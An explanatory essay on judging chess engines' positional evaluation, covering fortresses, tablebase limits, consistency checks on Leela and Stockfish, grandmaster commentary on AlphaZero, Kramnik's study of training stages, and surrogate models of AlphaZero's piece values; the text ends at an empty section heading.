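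The distinction between a champion and an expert applies to other games too. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position, while an expert finds the right move in every position that can arise. A champion can steer each game towards positions it knows, so its victories are weak evidence of its judgement in other positions. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) formalises these ideas as weak and strong mastery. It proves a limit on networks that see only the current Nim position and have a fixed amount of computation, and describes ways to overcome it, including adding recent positions to the input.

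Parity matters less in chess, but it does occur. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a pawn ending that imitates a small game of Nim. The policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 per cent and the winning move 20.7 per cent. But the value output rated the winning move much higher, and the search corrected the choice after three positions.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which the side with much less material draws because the opponent cannot break through. A person can sometimes prove that a position is a fortress without using a tablebase. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes an example, a study by William Rudolph, in a set of test positions for AlphaZero. In the study, White gives up both bishops to close the board. If Black takes them, each of White's eight pawns ends up face to face with a Black pawn. Black is then ahead by two rooks and a bishop, worth about thirteen pawns,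 but no Black piece can get past the pawns or capture one safely. White draws by moving the king back and forth.

Search helps little here, because every line the engine examines ends in another position where one side has a large material advantage, and the evaluation stays high. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that Stockfish may evaluate such a position as winning until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The essay adds that Stockfish's developers accept changes that win test games, and that fortresses are too rare to have justified special code.

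*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives a position from a game in which Leela held a fortress against Stockfish. Without search, the paper's own network assigned a probability of 92.8 per cent to the only drawing move and put the chance of a draw at 76.3 per cent. Stockfish evaluated the same position at +7 pawns after examining 11 billion positions. Its evaluation stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99 per cent, for more than a hundred moves. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position as practically a certain win. Leela then sacrificed its queen and closed every route into its own position, and the game was drawn after 132 moves.

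These examples are strong evidence that Leela's networks can recognise some fortresses that Stockfish's evaluation and search missed. They do not show how often this happens, because people published them as remarkable cases, and Monroe and Chalmers had trained the network that Leela used in their game. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), a blog on TCEC, mentions another fortress that Stockfish scored as winning for a while, but says that very large disagreements between the two engines are quite rare in recent finals.

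Newer engines may do better. The developers say Stockfish 18, from January 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", partly because it adjusts its evaluations according to patterns found during the search, but their announcement gives no figures. Martan (2026), in *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement*, reports an informal test from March on a composed position that White can draw. Leela chose the right first move at once but did not score the position as equal until the tenth move of the solution. A development version of Stockfish did not score it as equal until the eighth.

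An engine's moves can be right while its evaluation is wrong. A 2017 chess column in Business Standard describes a locked position by the physicist Roger Penrose that engines scored as lost for White but defended perfectly. A test based only on moves would miss this error, which could still make the engine lose points in other games. For instance, it might avoid an exchange that leads to a fortress because it scores the fortress as lost.

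### What a proven result leaves out

A proof shows whether a position is a win, draw or loss, but not how hard it is to play. A draw that requires twenty perfect moves counts the same as one that any move holds. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines popular openings that Stockfish scores as equal after a deep search, and finds that human results favoured one side in many of them. When the study repeated the measurement, about 69 per cent of the imbalance reappeared on average, rising towards 94 per cent for the most popular positions, where the data are less noisy. Stockfish's evaluation is not a proof, but a proven draw could produce the same imbalance in human results.

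This also makes evaluations harder to grade. AlphaZero's value output forecasts the result of a game between imperfect players, so a value of +0.3 in a drawn position may be a good forecast if White usually wins from there in practice. Tablebase tests of moves are easier to interpret than tablebase tests of evaluations, because a move that turns a proven win into a draw or a loss is always a mistake.

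The more serious limit is that tablebases cover only positions with few pieces. The position with the blocked bishop in the first section has eighteen, far too many for any tablebase. Space, weak squares and blocked pieces matter most when the board is full, so an engine could evaluate every four-piece ending correctly and still misjudge these features. Some evaluations of fortresses and locked positions can be proved with more pieces on the board, but such positions are unusual.

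### Four consistency checks

Consistency can be tested in ordinary middlegames. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Let two positions have the same true value v, and let a program evaluate them at a and b. Then

|a − b| ≤ |a − v| + |b − v|

so at least one of the evaluations is wrong by at least half the difference between them. The tester doesn't need to know v.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied four such checks to Leela. Each evaluation used a scale from −1 to +1 and a search of 400 positions. Three of the checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from games between masters.

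The first check uses forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who should win, so the evaluations before and after it must match once the tester adjusts for whose turn it is.

The second is board symmetry. Pawns move in one direction and castling requires the king and rook to be on particular squares, but the other rules work the same in every direction. A position without pawns or castling rights therefore keeps its value when rotated or reflected. Such positions are rare in real games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 of them at random, each with the same four pieces for both sides.

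A tester can use mirrored positions on any board. To mirror a position, the tester swaps White's and Black's set-ups and switches the side to move. The rules treat the two colours alike, so the player to move has the same prospects as before.

The last check is to play the engine's recommended move and compare its evaluations before and after. Leela's evaluation of a position is its evaluation of the best move it has found, so both evaluations describe the same position. A small difference between them is acceptable because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on.

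They ran the same checks on Stockfish 15.1, once with its neural network and once with its old handcrafted evaluation. To make all three programs equally strong, they let Stockfish search 81,000 positions with the network and 4.1 million with the handcrafted evaluation. The table shows how often two matching evaluations differed by more than 0.25, which is 12.5 percentage points of expected score:

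| Check | Leela | Stockfish, network | Stockfish, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Recommended move | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Forced move | 0.05% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Mirrored position | 0.01% | 4.7% | 1.4% |

Leela's column cannot be compared directly with the others, because Stockfish reports a certain win once its advantage is large enough, while Leela does so only after finding a forced checkmate. This inflates Stockfish's differences. Smaller failures were much more common. Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of the symmetry tests and 19.5 per cent of the tests with recommended moves.

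Leela's network receives every position from the point of view of the side to move, so a position and its mirror image are almost the same input. Its near-perfect result on mirrored positions therefore reflects the design of the input and is not evidence of chess knowledge.

### A failing pair

In one position from a master game, Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning. When Fluri and colleagues played the move and had Leela evaluate the new position, it gave Black a 0 per cent chance. Both figures are estimates for the position after the rook move, so at least one is off by 34 percentage points or more.

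The check alone does not show which figure is wrong. In this case it is the first, because the search missed that the rook move lets White attack the king and force checkmate. That mistake is tactical, so it provides little evidence about Leela's positional judgement. A tester interested in positional judgement would have to remove the failing pairs that a short forcing sequence explains.

### What more search changes

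More search makes engines more consistent. In the test with recommended moves, Leela's share of differences above 0.25 fell as follows:

| Positions searched | Differences above 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 0.03% |

Most of the drop in failures comes with the first hundred positions searched. After that, searching eight times as many positions, 3,200 instead of 400, cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on their size.

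Search also explains why the handcrafted version of Stockfish looked more consistent than the newer one. When Fluri and colleagues cut its search to the same 81,000 positions, its failure rate on board symmetry rose from 1.2 to 12.4 per cent, compared with the network's 3.6 per cent. On the other three checks, it then did about as well as the newer version or worse.

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish with a search of only 10 plies. They found the inconsistencies again under the original conditions, but Stockfish was much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. They concluded that metamorphic testing is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

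That conclusion is fair if the goal is to repair Stockfish, since a failure that disappears with normal search time hardly affects its play. The shallow results are more useful for assessing judgement, because an inconsistency that disappears with deeper search was still a fault in the evaluation or the early search, even though later calculation made up for it. The best test of a network's judgement is therefore to run the checks without any search.

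### Why passing is not enough

A perfectly accurate evaluation would pass all four checks, so a large failure always reveals an error. Passing is much weaker evidence that an evaluation is accurate. A program that values every position at zero contains no information about chess, but it would pass all four checks because its evaluation stays at zero after a forced or recommended move, and also when someone rotates the board or swaps the colours.

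More realistic programs can also be consistently wrong. An evaluation that only counts pieces gives the same result for a position and its mirror image, so it would rate the position with the blocked bishop as equal both times. The checks detect only errors that differ between the two positions of a pair. A program that misjudges a general feature, such as a blocked piece, will probably misjudge it equally in both positions, and the checks would miss the error.

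Programs can also rank differently on consistency and accuracy. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six general-purpose language models to evaluate chess positions. All six did badly when the board was rotated by 180 degrees, evaluating the original and rotated positions within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6 per cent of pairs. On the other tests, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to Stockfish's evaluations.

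Hu and colleagues also used pairs of nearly identical positions, one move apart, whose Stockfish evaluations differ by at least 80 centipawns. A program that calls every position equal fails this test. But the test assumes that both Stockfish evaluations are right, so it again depends on a reference engine.

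## What can expert commentary on AlphaZero establish?

Proven results and consistency checks can show that an evaluation is wrong, but they don't identify the features behind it. A grandmaster can judge who stands better in a crowded middlegame and explain why. Several grandmasters did this with AlphaZero's games, and much of its reputation for positional understanding comes from their commentary. Most of them knew who had won, and many worked from games that someone had picked as attractive. A later study with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik avoided some of these problems and led to an experiment.

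### What DeepMind released

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so outsiders have had to judge it from games, opening statistics and lines of analysis. In December 2017 the company released ten games from a 100-game match against Stockfish. AlphaZero won all ten, although 72 of the 100 games were draws. A year later DeepMind released 110 games from the 1,000-game match and 100 from a match with prescribed openings. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that the first ten games in each set are the favourites of Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster and former British champion.

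Sadler and Natasha Regan, who has played for England, had much more material for *Game Changer* (2019), the best-known book on AlphaZero's chess. They had access to unpublished games and evaluations, and DeepMind's staff ran test games and positions for them.

The book follows in detail AlphaZero's choice of its 30th move, as White, in a game from the 2018 match. After a search of 64 positions, the policy still gave its highest probability, 29.8 per cent, to a bishop move and only 10.2 per cent to a pawn advance in the centre. But the expected score was 87.1 per cent after the pawn advance and 60.1 per cent after the bishop move. These figures show which move AlphaZero favoured, but the explanation comes from Sadler, who writes that AlphaZero was forcing open the centre to give its bishops diagonals for an attack on the king. He had expected a different plan, with the pieces lined up on an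 open file.

All commentary on AlphaZero has this gap between the program's numbers and the expert's words. In *GM Joel Benjamin's analysis of the match AlphaZero vs. Stockfish*, the grandmaster suggests that the gap even explains why people call the program intuitive. Conventional engines display a line of moves that confirms their choice, but Benjamin says that people cannot work out the justification for AlphaZero's decisions.

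### Claims about style

Sadler and Regan describe AlphaZero as a player that keeps its own pieces active and restricts the opponent's, especially the king. It often pushes a rook's pawn towards the enemy king and gives up material for long-term advantages. Garry Kasparov (2018) similarly wrote in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that AlphaZero puts the activity of its pieces ahead of material and has a dynamic style like his own. He added that most programs reflect their programmers' prejudices, but that AlphaZero programs itself. He concluded that "its style reflects the truth", though a reviewer in the London Review of Books could not tell whether he was joking.

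Taken literally, Kasparov's argument fails, because a program can be free of human prejudice and still have arbitrary habits of its own. AlphaZero's openings provide a test. In the Ruy Lopez, White brings a bishop to b5 on the third move. Black's two main replies are to bring a knight to f6, which is called the Berlin Defence, or to push a pawn to a6. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. At the end of training, the policy gave these probabilities:

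| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

McGrath and colleagues point out that there is little theoretical difference between the two moves, so none of the runs is necessarily wrong. But the strong preference in each run depended on chance. Commentators in 2018 had only one run to look at, which settled on the Berlin. McGourty joked that Kramnik, who had made the defence famous in 2000, seemed to have found the Holy Grail of chess. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Magnus Carlsen's coach, Peter Heine Nielsen (2019), found it hard to see any reason for the choice except that the Berlin is good or even optimal. The same argument applied to two of the four later runs would have favoured the other move.

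The preference was not stable within the 2018 run either. The Berlin was the most common opening in AlphaZero's games against itself after about 300,000 training steps, but ChessBase reports that the classical Ruy Lopez had replaced it by step 608,000, before the Berlin returned at the end. Matthew Lai, a DeepMind engineer, told Sadler and Regan in an interview that AlphaZero often dropped well-known openings during training because it had found ways to refute them. The Berlin's replacement and return cast doubt on this explanation. Some of the changes may have been refutations, but others may have been drift between moves of nearly equal value.

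Claims about style are more convincing when measurements support them. Sadler and Regan measured king mobility, the number of squares available to each king, and found that AlphaZero's king usually had more than its opponent's. Nielsen noticed that late in the game this difference may only reflect the results, since AlphaZero won far more often than it lost and a checkmated king has no available squares. However, the same difference appeared in the opening phase, where this explanation is much weaker.

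Sadler reviewed the final of TCEC season 17 between Stockfish and Leela, which follows AlphaZero's method. The engines played each opening twice with colours reversed, and in seven openings White won both games. Sadler reports in *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish's wins in these openings took 62 moves on average and Leela's took 134. Stockfish, which then still used a handcrafted evaluation, won by quick attacks and Leela by slow pressure, so learning from self-play does not by itself produce a style like Kasparov's. Nielsen acknowledges that the ten games of 2017 strongly shaped AlphaZero's reputation for aggression, although he thinks the 2018 games support it.

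Sadler also wrote that, in the season 17 final, Stockfish suffered with Black in almost any pawn structure resembling the King's Indian, the Benoni or the French, openings in which pawns often block the centre. This is more useful than a label such as "dynamic" because it is specific enough to test. Anyone can collect new games with these structures and see whether Stockfish does worse in them.

### Commentary on the Carlsen–Caruana match

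In November 2018, Sadler used AlphaZero to analyse the world championship match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana. He let it search each position for one minute and wrote down its main line. He covered all of the first eight games, so nobody could have chosen them to make the program look good.

Some of AlphaZero's judgements matched general opinion. In the eighth game, Caruana made a pawn move that commentators had already criticised. *AlphaZero on Carlsen-Caruana Games 1-8* (McGourty, 2018) reports that AlphaZero put White's expected score at 93 per cent if Caruana had moved his queen to h5 instead. Other judgements contradicted general opinion. AlphaZero also chose the rook move that Caruana had played one turn earlier, which critics disliked. In the fourth game, it preferred a knight move that nobody had played before. In the sixth game, it missed a forced checkmate in 36 moves, which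 is a failure of calculation rather than positional judgement.

All twelve games were drawn, so their results cannot settle any of this. Sadler and Regan (2019), in *NIC*, explain that AlphaZero's evaluation is a forecast of how it would score against itself. Caruana's failure to win the eighth game is therefore not evidence for or against the 93 per cent figure, especially as he did not play the move.

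Other engines can provide a check on expert commentary. In the first game, White had to recapture a pawn on d4 with either a bishop or a knight. AlphaZero preferred the bishop. Sadler preferred the knight, and he thought AlphaZero's choice was related to its tendency to exploit weak squares, since White would exchange the bishops that defend the dark squares and then push a pawn to e5. Users of a computer chess forum compared engines in *DeepMinds AlphaZero Analysis Of World Champs 2018!*, a thread started by supersharp77. Stockfish 9 chose the knight, but a newer development version chose the bishop and put White 0.71 pawns ahead. Leela also chose the bishop, evaluating it at 0.83 pawns and the knight at 0.39.

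AlphaZero's move looks right, and at least one newer engine with a handcrafted evaluation also favoured it. This agreement supports the move but not Sadler's explanation of it. Leela's main line followed the sequence Sadler described, with an exchange of bishops and the pawn push three moves later, but the engines may have favoured the capture for another reason, such as the safety of the knight.

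### Two judgements that later engines revisited

Sadler and Regan were struck by how often Stockfish gave 0.00, meaning complete equality, in positions where AlphaZero evaluated its own side as better. In *AlphaZero vs the Drawn Evaluation*, the chess.com blogger novacek took two similar positions from games AlphaZero won and ran them through Stockfish 10, a later version than the one that lost the match.

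In one of them, AlphaZero had White and Black was to move. Stockfish 10 evaluated the position at 0.0 if Black captured on f5 with the queen, and at 0.6 pawns in White's favor after either of its next two choices. AlphaZero went on to win, and novacek concluded that Stockfish had been wrong. That doesn't follow, because the position may have been a draw that depended on one precise move, in which case White could win later even if the evaluation was correct.

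Part of the disagreement may come from how the programs calculate their evaluations. Stockfish reports the value of the best line it has found, while AlphaZero's running average also includes lines where the opponent goes wrong, especially early in the search. If the opponent has one reply that keeps the position equal and the others are bad, Stockfish can show 0.00 while AlphaZero shows an advantage, even if both programs assign the same value to every resulting position. Sadler and Regan think this averaging gives AlphaZero its intuitive feel for positions. If so, some of what looks like better judgement comes from the search.

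In the other position, AlphaZero had Black, and the newer engine, Stockfish 10, did come to favour Black after searching deeper. Its evaluation changed from 0.4 pawns in White's favour to a full pawn in Black's while novacek was still writing. This shows that Stockfish's first evaluation was poor, but not how AlphaZero found the right plan. The comparison is also incomplete, because it includes AlphaZero's wins but not its evaluations at the time.

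In a test game in the Grünfeld Defence, with the first nine moves fixed, AlphaZero played Black and gave up a pawn by advancing it to f4. Sadler had studied the line seriously but had never considered the idea. For some time he could not decide whether AlphaZero "was hating its position" and gambling, or whether the sacrifice was sound. Nielsen thinks Black was already worse and this was the best move available.

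AlphaZero drew its game with Stockfish. In the 2019 TCEC final, Stockfish and AllieStein, another engine with a neural network, each played Black in the same line. Sadler reports in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish drew in 167 moves and AllieStein lost in 64. Two draws and a loss are too few to prove anything, but they fit Nielsen's explanation better than the idea that AlphaZero had discovered an advantage. The case also shows that an expert can learn little from a move alone, because a bold sacrifice can come from a favourable evaluation or from a very poor one. AlphaZero's value before the move would have distinguished the two.

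Rechecking such positions with today's Stockfish would be easy but less informative than it seems, because Stockfish's network was trained on data from Leela, a program of the same kind as AlphaZero.

### Why the commentary is weak evidence

Selecting games can create a pattern that looks like a style. After studying three of the ten games from 2017, Mackenzie noticed that AlphaZero had sacrificed a piece in all three for compensation that took at least 15 or 20 moves to emerge, and wrote, "To me this can't be an accident." It probably wasn't, but the choice of games may partly explain the pattern. DeepMind had picked ten wins from a 100-game match. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games, so any game in which it sacrificed a piece and didn't win must have been a draw, and the sample included none of the 72 draws.

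Knowing the result can also bias commentary, because it is easier to find strengths in a position that won. In one game of the 2019 final, Stockfish evaluated a King's Indian position at 0.00 after 19 moves. Sadler considered White's advantage extremely serious, because White's knight could reach d4 and White could open the queenside at will. He compared the position with a game from 1956 in which a Black pawn on c5 kept White's pieces out of d4. He wrote this after AllieStein had won the game with White. He may well have reached the same verdict without knowing the result, but a reader cannot tell.

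Privileged access made *Game Changer* possible but also hard to check. DeepMind supplied the material, and one of its researchers, Nenad Tomašev, reviewed the chess content. Outsiders could not run AlphaZero on positions they chose. Leela partly solves this problem, and a forum user reported that Leela made the same moves as AlphaZero throughout the analysis of the first Carlsen–Caruana game. This suggests that the method reliably produces such moves, but not that the moves are right.

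Counting commentators also overstates how much independent opinion there is. Sadler co-wrote the book with Regan, picked favourite games for the public release and presented the championship analysis. Silver and colleagues also quote him on AlphaZero's style in DeepMind's announcement. The columnist Raymond Keene likened AlphaZero to Kasparov in *Game changer* (Keene, 2019), but he was reporting the conclusion of Sadler and Regan's book, for which Kasparov had written the foreword. When several articles agree, they may be repeating one expert's impression.

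Commentators also offer several explanations for AlphaZero's style. Sadler and Regan attribute it partly to averaging over many lines. Lai suggests that a neural network can give a feature such as mobility a large weight in some positions and a small one in others, which a handcrafted sum does poorly. Kasparov credits the absence of human programming. All three properties are present in every game AlphaZero played, so we cannot tell from the games which of them matters. To find out, an experimenter would have to change one and keep the others.

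Commentary is stronger evidence when the expert commits to a prediction. In another game from the 2018 match, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to a4, a move that none of Sadler's engines rated highly. He predicted that after Black's most natural reply, White would bring the rook to a3 and swing it across the board towards the king. When he later ran the position on AlphaZero, it produced that plan, with an expected score of 88.7 per cent. This is good evidence that Sadler understood the idea, because he could have been wrong, as he sometimes was. In another game he expected AlphaZero to exchange a bishop for a knight, but it gave up a valuable pawn to restrict White's pieces instead. Sadler reports both cases, but nobody kept a full list of his predictions, so his success rate is unknown.

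### Kramnik's assessment

McGrath and colleagues designed their study with several of these problems in mind. They wanted to know what AlphaZero learns early in training, so they saved versions of the network after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 of its million training steps. Each version played the next one. Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, received 100 random games from each of the three pairings and described how the two versions differed. He did this before seeing the study's other quantitative results.

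In the games between the versions at 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, Kramnik thought the main difference was in how they valued material. The earlier version valued pieces only crudely in complex positions and lost through bad exchanges. From 32,000 to 64,000 steps, he found the later version somewhat stronger in every respect, with the main improvement in king safety. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. King safety improved again from 64,000 to 128,000 steps. The later version could predict which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended and won with the extra material. He saw less difference in positional play and endgames.

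The games were sampled at random, so nobody could choose striking ones, and Kramnik gave his account before seeing the measurements, so he could not have fitted it to them. A regression of AlphaZero's value on chess concepts, described in the next section, also showed material emerging first and king safety later.

This match is encouraging but not very surprising. Beginners also learn the value of the pieces before they learn to judge an attack, so an expert could have guessed the order without looking at any games. Kramnik was the only judge, and he would have known from the results which version was stronger even if nobody had told him. His most useful claims are the specific ones. For instance, if the 32,000-step version overestimated its own attacks, its value output should be too high in positions where it is attacking, and a researcher could measure that directly.

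### Does tactical skill come first?

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skills before positional ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that search depth explains this order. Early in training, the policy gives similar probabilities to all moves, so the search is broad and shallow. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 900 ways to play the next two plies, more than the 800 simulations AlphaZero used for each move in training. If the policy narrows the choice to three moves in each position, the same number of simulations can cover all 729 sequences of six plies. Tactics often produce results within a few moves, while positional advantages take longer, so AlphaZero would need deeper search to learn positional skills.

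On this account, the late improvement in positional play comes from looking further ahead, with help from a better policy. The improvement would not require the value output to be more accurate in quiet positions.

To test the remark, Kramnik chose ten quiet opening lines, including the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined, and ten sharp ones, including the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian. Theory considers all of them equal for both sides. Each pair of versions played 100 games from every line at about one second a move, or 1,000 games for each set of openings. All results are from the later version's point of view:

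| Training steps | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 89.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 87.7% | 343 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 70.6% | 152 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 67.0% | 123 |

The later version gained more in the tactical openings both times, as one would expect from Kramnik's remark. McGrath and colleagues call the difference marginal and the evidence circumstantial.

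Some of the difference could be chance. If W is the share of wins, D the share of draws and S the score, the variance of a single game's result is

V = W + D/4 − S²

and the standard error of the gap between two sets of 1,000 games is

√((V₁ + V₂) / 1000)

For the earlier pair of versions, the variances of 0.063 and 0.052 give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The gap in score is 1.4 points, or 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. For the later pair, the standard error is 1.4 points and the gap is 3.6 points, or 2.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in a hundred.

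These figures understate the uncertainty because they treat all 1,000 games as independent. Each set contains only ten opening lines, and games from the same line tend to have similar results. Suppose the later version's true score varied between lines with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the ten lines are meant to represent quiet or sharp openings in general, the standard error of the larger gap rises to 2.6 points, and the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. More games from the same lines would hardly reduce this error, so the experiment needed more openings.

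### Why the gaps cannot settle the order

Even a gap much larger than chance would produce would be hard to interpret, because the quiet openings produced many more draws. Each draw scores half a point, so frequent draws pull the stronger side's score towards 50 per cent. The same improvement in skill could therefore give a smaller Elo gain in quiet openings.

Leaving out the draws reverses the result, so that AlphaZero appears to have improved more in positional openings. The 64,000-step version won 95.3 per cent of its decisive games against the 32,000-step version in tactical openings and 98.5 per cent in positional ones. When the 128,000-step version played the 64,000-step version, the figures were 81.1 and 90.9 per cent. Decisive games are not a fair sample either, since draws also contain information about skill. Because the answer depends on how the analyst treats draws, the experiment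 has not established which skill improved more.

Even a larger tactical gain would not show that AlphaZero learned tactics first. If it had acquired most of its positional skill before step 32,000, it would have had less left to learn, and its later positional gains would be small, as the Elo figures suggest. Evidence that tactics came first would have to include a stage at which positional gains caught up. The Elo gains show no such stage, and the experiment stopped at 128,000 of the million training steps.

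The openings also separate tactical from positional skill only roughly. A game that begins quietly can end with a blunder, particularly between half-trained programs with one second a move, and a Najdorf can turn into a slow endgame. Testing each version on individual positions, sorted into tactical and positional ones, would be more direct. Running each version without search would then show whether its judgement had improved or it was only calculating more deeply.

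### What a sound expert study would need

A few changes would turn Kramnik's assessment into a proper experiment. The judges should not know which program played which side or who won. The researchers should therefore remove the names and cut each game off while it is still undecided, because the final moves give away the result. Some games should be between two copies of the same network, to test whether judges report differences in understanding where none exist.

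Several grandmasters should separately assess games drawn at random. They could begin with a simple task, such as picking the more trained version in each of 40 games. A judge who guesses will average 20 correct answers and get 26 or more only about 4 per cent of the time. The judges would also choose, from a list fixed beforehand, the feature that differs most between the two versions, so that researchers could count how often the judges agree.

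The judges would then turn their explanations into predictions about positions that neither they nor the programs have seen. A judge who thinks an early version neglects king safety might predict that it will overrate its chances whenever its own king is exposed. The researchers would build pairs of positions that differ as little as possible except in king safety, run both versions on them, and publish every prediction, including those that failed.

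## How do learned evaluations compare with human and handcrafted ones?

The grandmasters who explained AlphaZero's moves had to guess at its reasons. The reasons behind a handcrafted evaluation are easier to identify because its programmers wrote each one as a weighted term. Researchers can therefore measure how much of a network's evaluation those terms account for. They can also compare how networks and people value the pieces and which openings they choose.

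### What the handcrafted evaluation counts

Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation adds up its terms, each of which is one side's score for some feature minus the other side's. The program calculates a middlegame and an endgame value for each term and blends them according to the material left on the board. Version 14.1, which Pálsson and Björnsson studied in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, had thirteen terms:

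| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Material | The value of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stand on |
| Imbalance | Bonuses for certain combinations of pieces, mainly a pair of bishops |
| Winnable | A reduction in endings that are hard to win, such as queen against rook |
| Pawns | Weaknesses such as isolated or doubled pawns |
| Passed pawns | Bonuses for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, rising as they advance |
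| Knights | Bonuses for knights on strong, protected squares |
| Bishops | Similar bonuses, and penalties for bishops on the same colour as their own pawns |
| Rooks | Bonuses for rooks on files without pawns, or without pawns of their own colour |
| Queens | Penalties for queens exposed to pins and discovered attacks |
| Mobility | How many safe squares the pieces can move to |
| King safety | Enemy pieces attacking squares near the king, and the pawns sheltering it |
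| Threats | Undefended pieces, and safe pawn moves that attack a more valuable piece |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in a side's own part of the centre |

The blocked bishop from the first section costs Black points under both bishops and mobility.

Stockfish has had no readable evaluation since 2023, so researchers who need one still use old versions. McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8, AlphaZero's opponent in 2018, partly so that readers could relate their results to Sadler and Regan's book. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the old engine's strength does not matter when researchers use its evaluation terms only to describe a position, because they don't have to treat the terms' total as correct.

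### A readable imitation of AlphaZero's value

A surrogate model is a simple formula fitted to imitate a network's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues built theirs from 100,000 positions in human games. For each position they calculated a set of concepts and recorded the value output of AlphaZero's network, without search. They then fitted the formula

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where v̂ is the imitated value, each c is a concept, each w is the weight on that concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the range of the value output, and the network's own last step uses it too. If pawns were the only concept, with a weight of 0.2 and b at zero, one extra pawn would give a value of 0.20, five would give 0.76 and ten would give 0.96. Each additional pawn matters less once a side is winning.

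McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimise the average of |v̂ − v|, where v is the network's actual output. They used absolute error because the more usual squared error gave piece weights that were systematically too low. They repeated the fit for networks saved at different stages of training, which shows how the weights changed as AlphaZero learned.

They used two sets of concepts. The first was the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The second was six of Stockfish 8's terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each of the six terms by its standard deviation so that its weight shows the effect of a typical difference in that term, regardless of its units.

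### The values of the pieces

A piece's value in pawns is its weight divided by the pawn's weight. AlphaZero's piece values approached the textbook values after 128,000 of its million training steps. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study of alternative rules for chess, also estimates piece values for ordinary chess from a sample of AlphaZero's games.

Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, estimated piece values from human games. He took one position from each of about three million Lichess games and fitted a model that predicts the winner from the difference in pieces and the players' ratings.

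| Source | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Human games | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |

AlphaZero trained without human games, yet its piece values are close to those derived from human results, including a slightly higher value for the bishop than for the knight. This is good evidence that it learned what material is worth, but little evidence of positional understanding, since beginners learn the same values.

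The figures also depend on which positions the researcher includes. Pav's figures come from positions in which the next move is not a capture. When he included the others, the knight's value fell to about 2.4 pawns and the queen's to about 8.0, because some of the extra pieces were about to be recaptured. Differences of a few tenths of a pawn between the rows of the table therefore mean little.

### What mattered first

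In the fit with Stockfish's terms, no weight differed reliably from zero before training. According to McGrath and colleagues, the weights for material and space were the first to differ, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 steps on. The weight for imbalance stayed close to zero.

The date for space is uncertain. The preprint of the same study described space as a late and fairly weak term, while the published version, which averages over three training runs, places it among the first. A statistical test can detect a very small weight, so an early date does not mean that the term had much influence. In both versions, material came before king safety and mobility.

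This order resembles the one Kramnik described from the games, but it has two possible explanations. The network may not yet have been able to detect an exposed king, or it may have detected one and given it little weight. The value output predicts the results of AlphaZero's games against itself, and early in training both sides were too weak to carry out an attack. Extra material may then have decided most games regardless of king safety, in which case a low weight on king safety was accurate. The surrogate cannot distinguish between these explanations because it only relates the concepts to the output.

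### Stockfish against its own network

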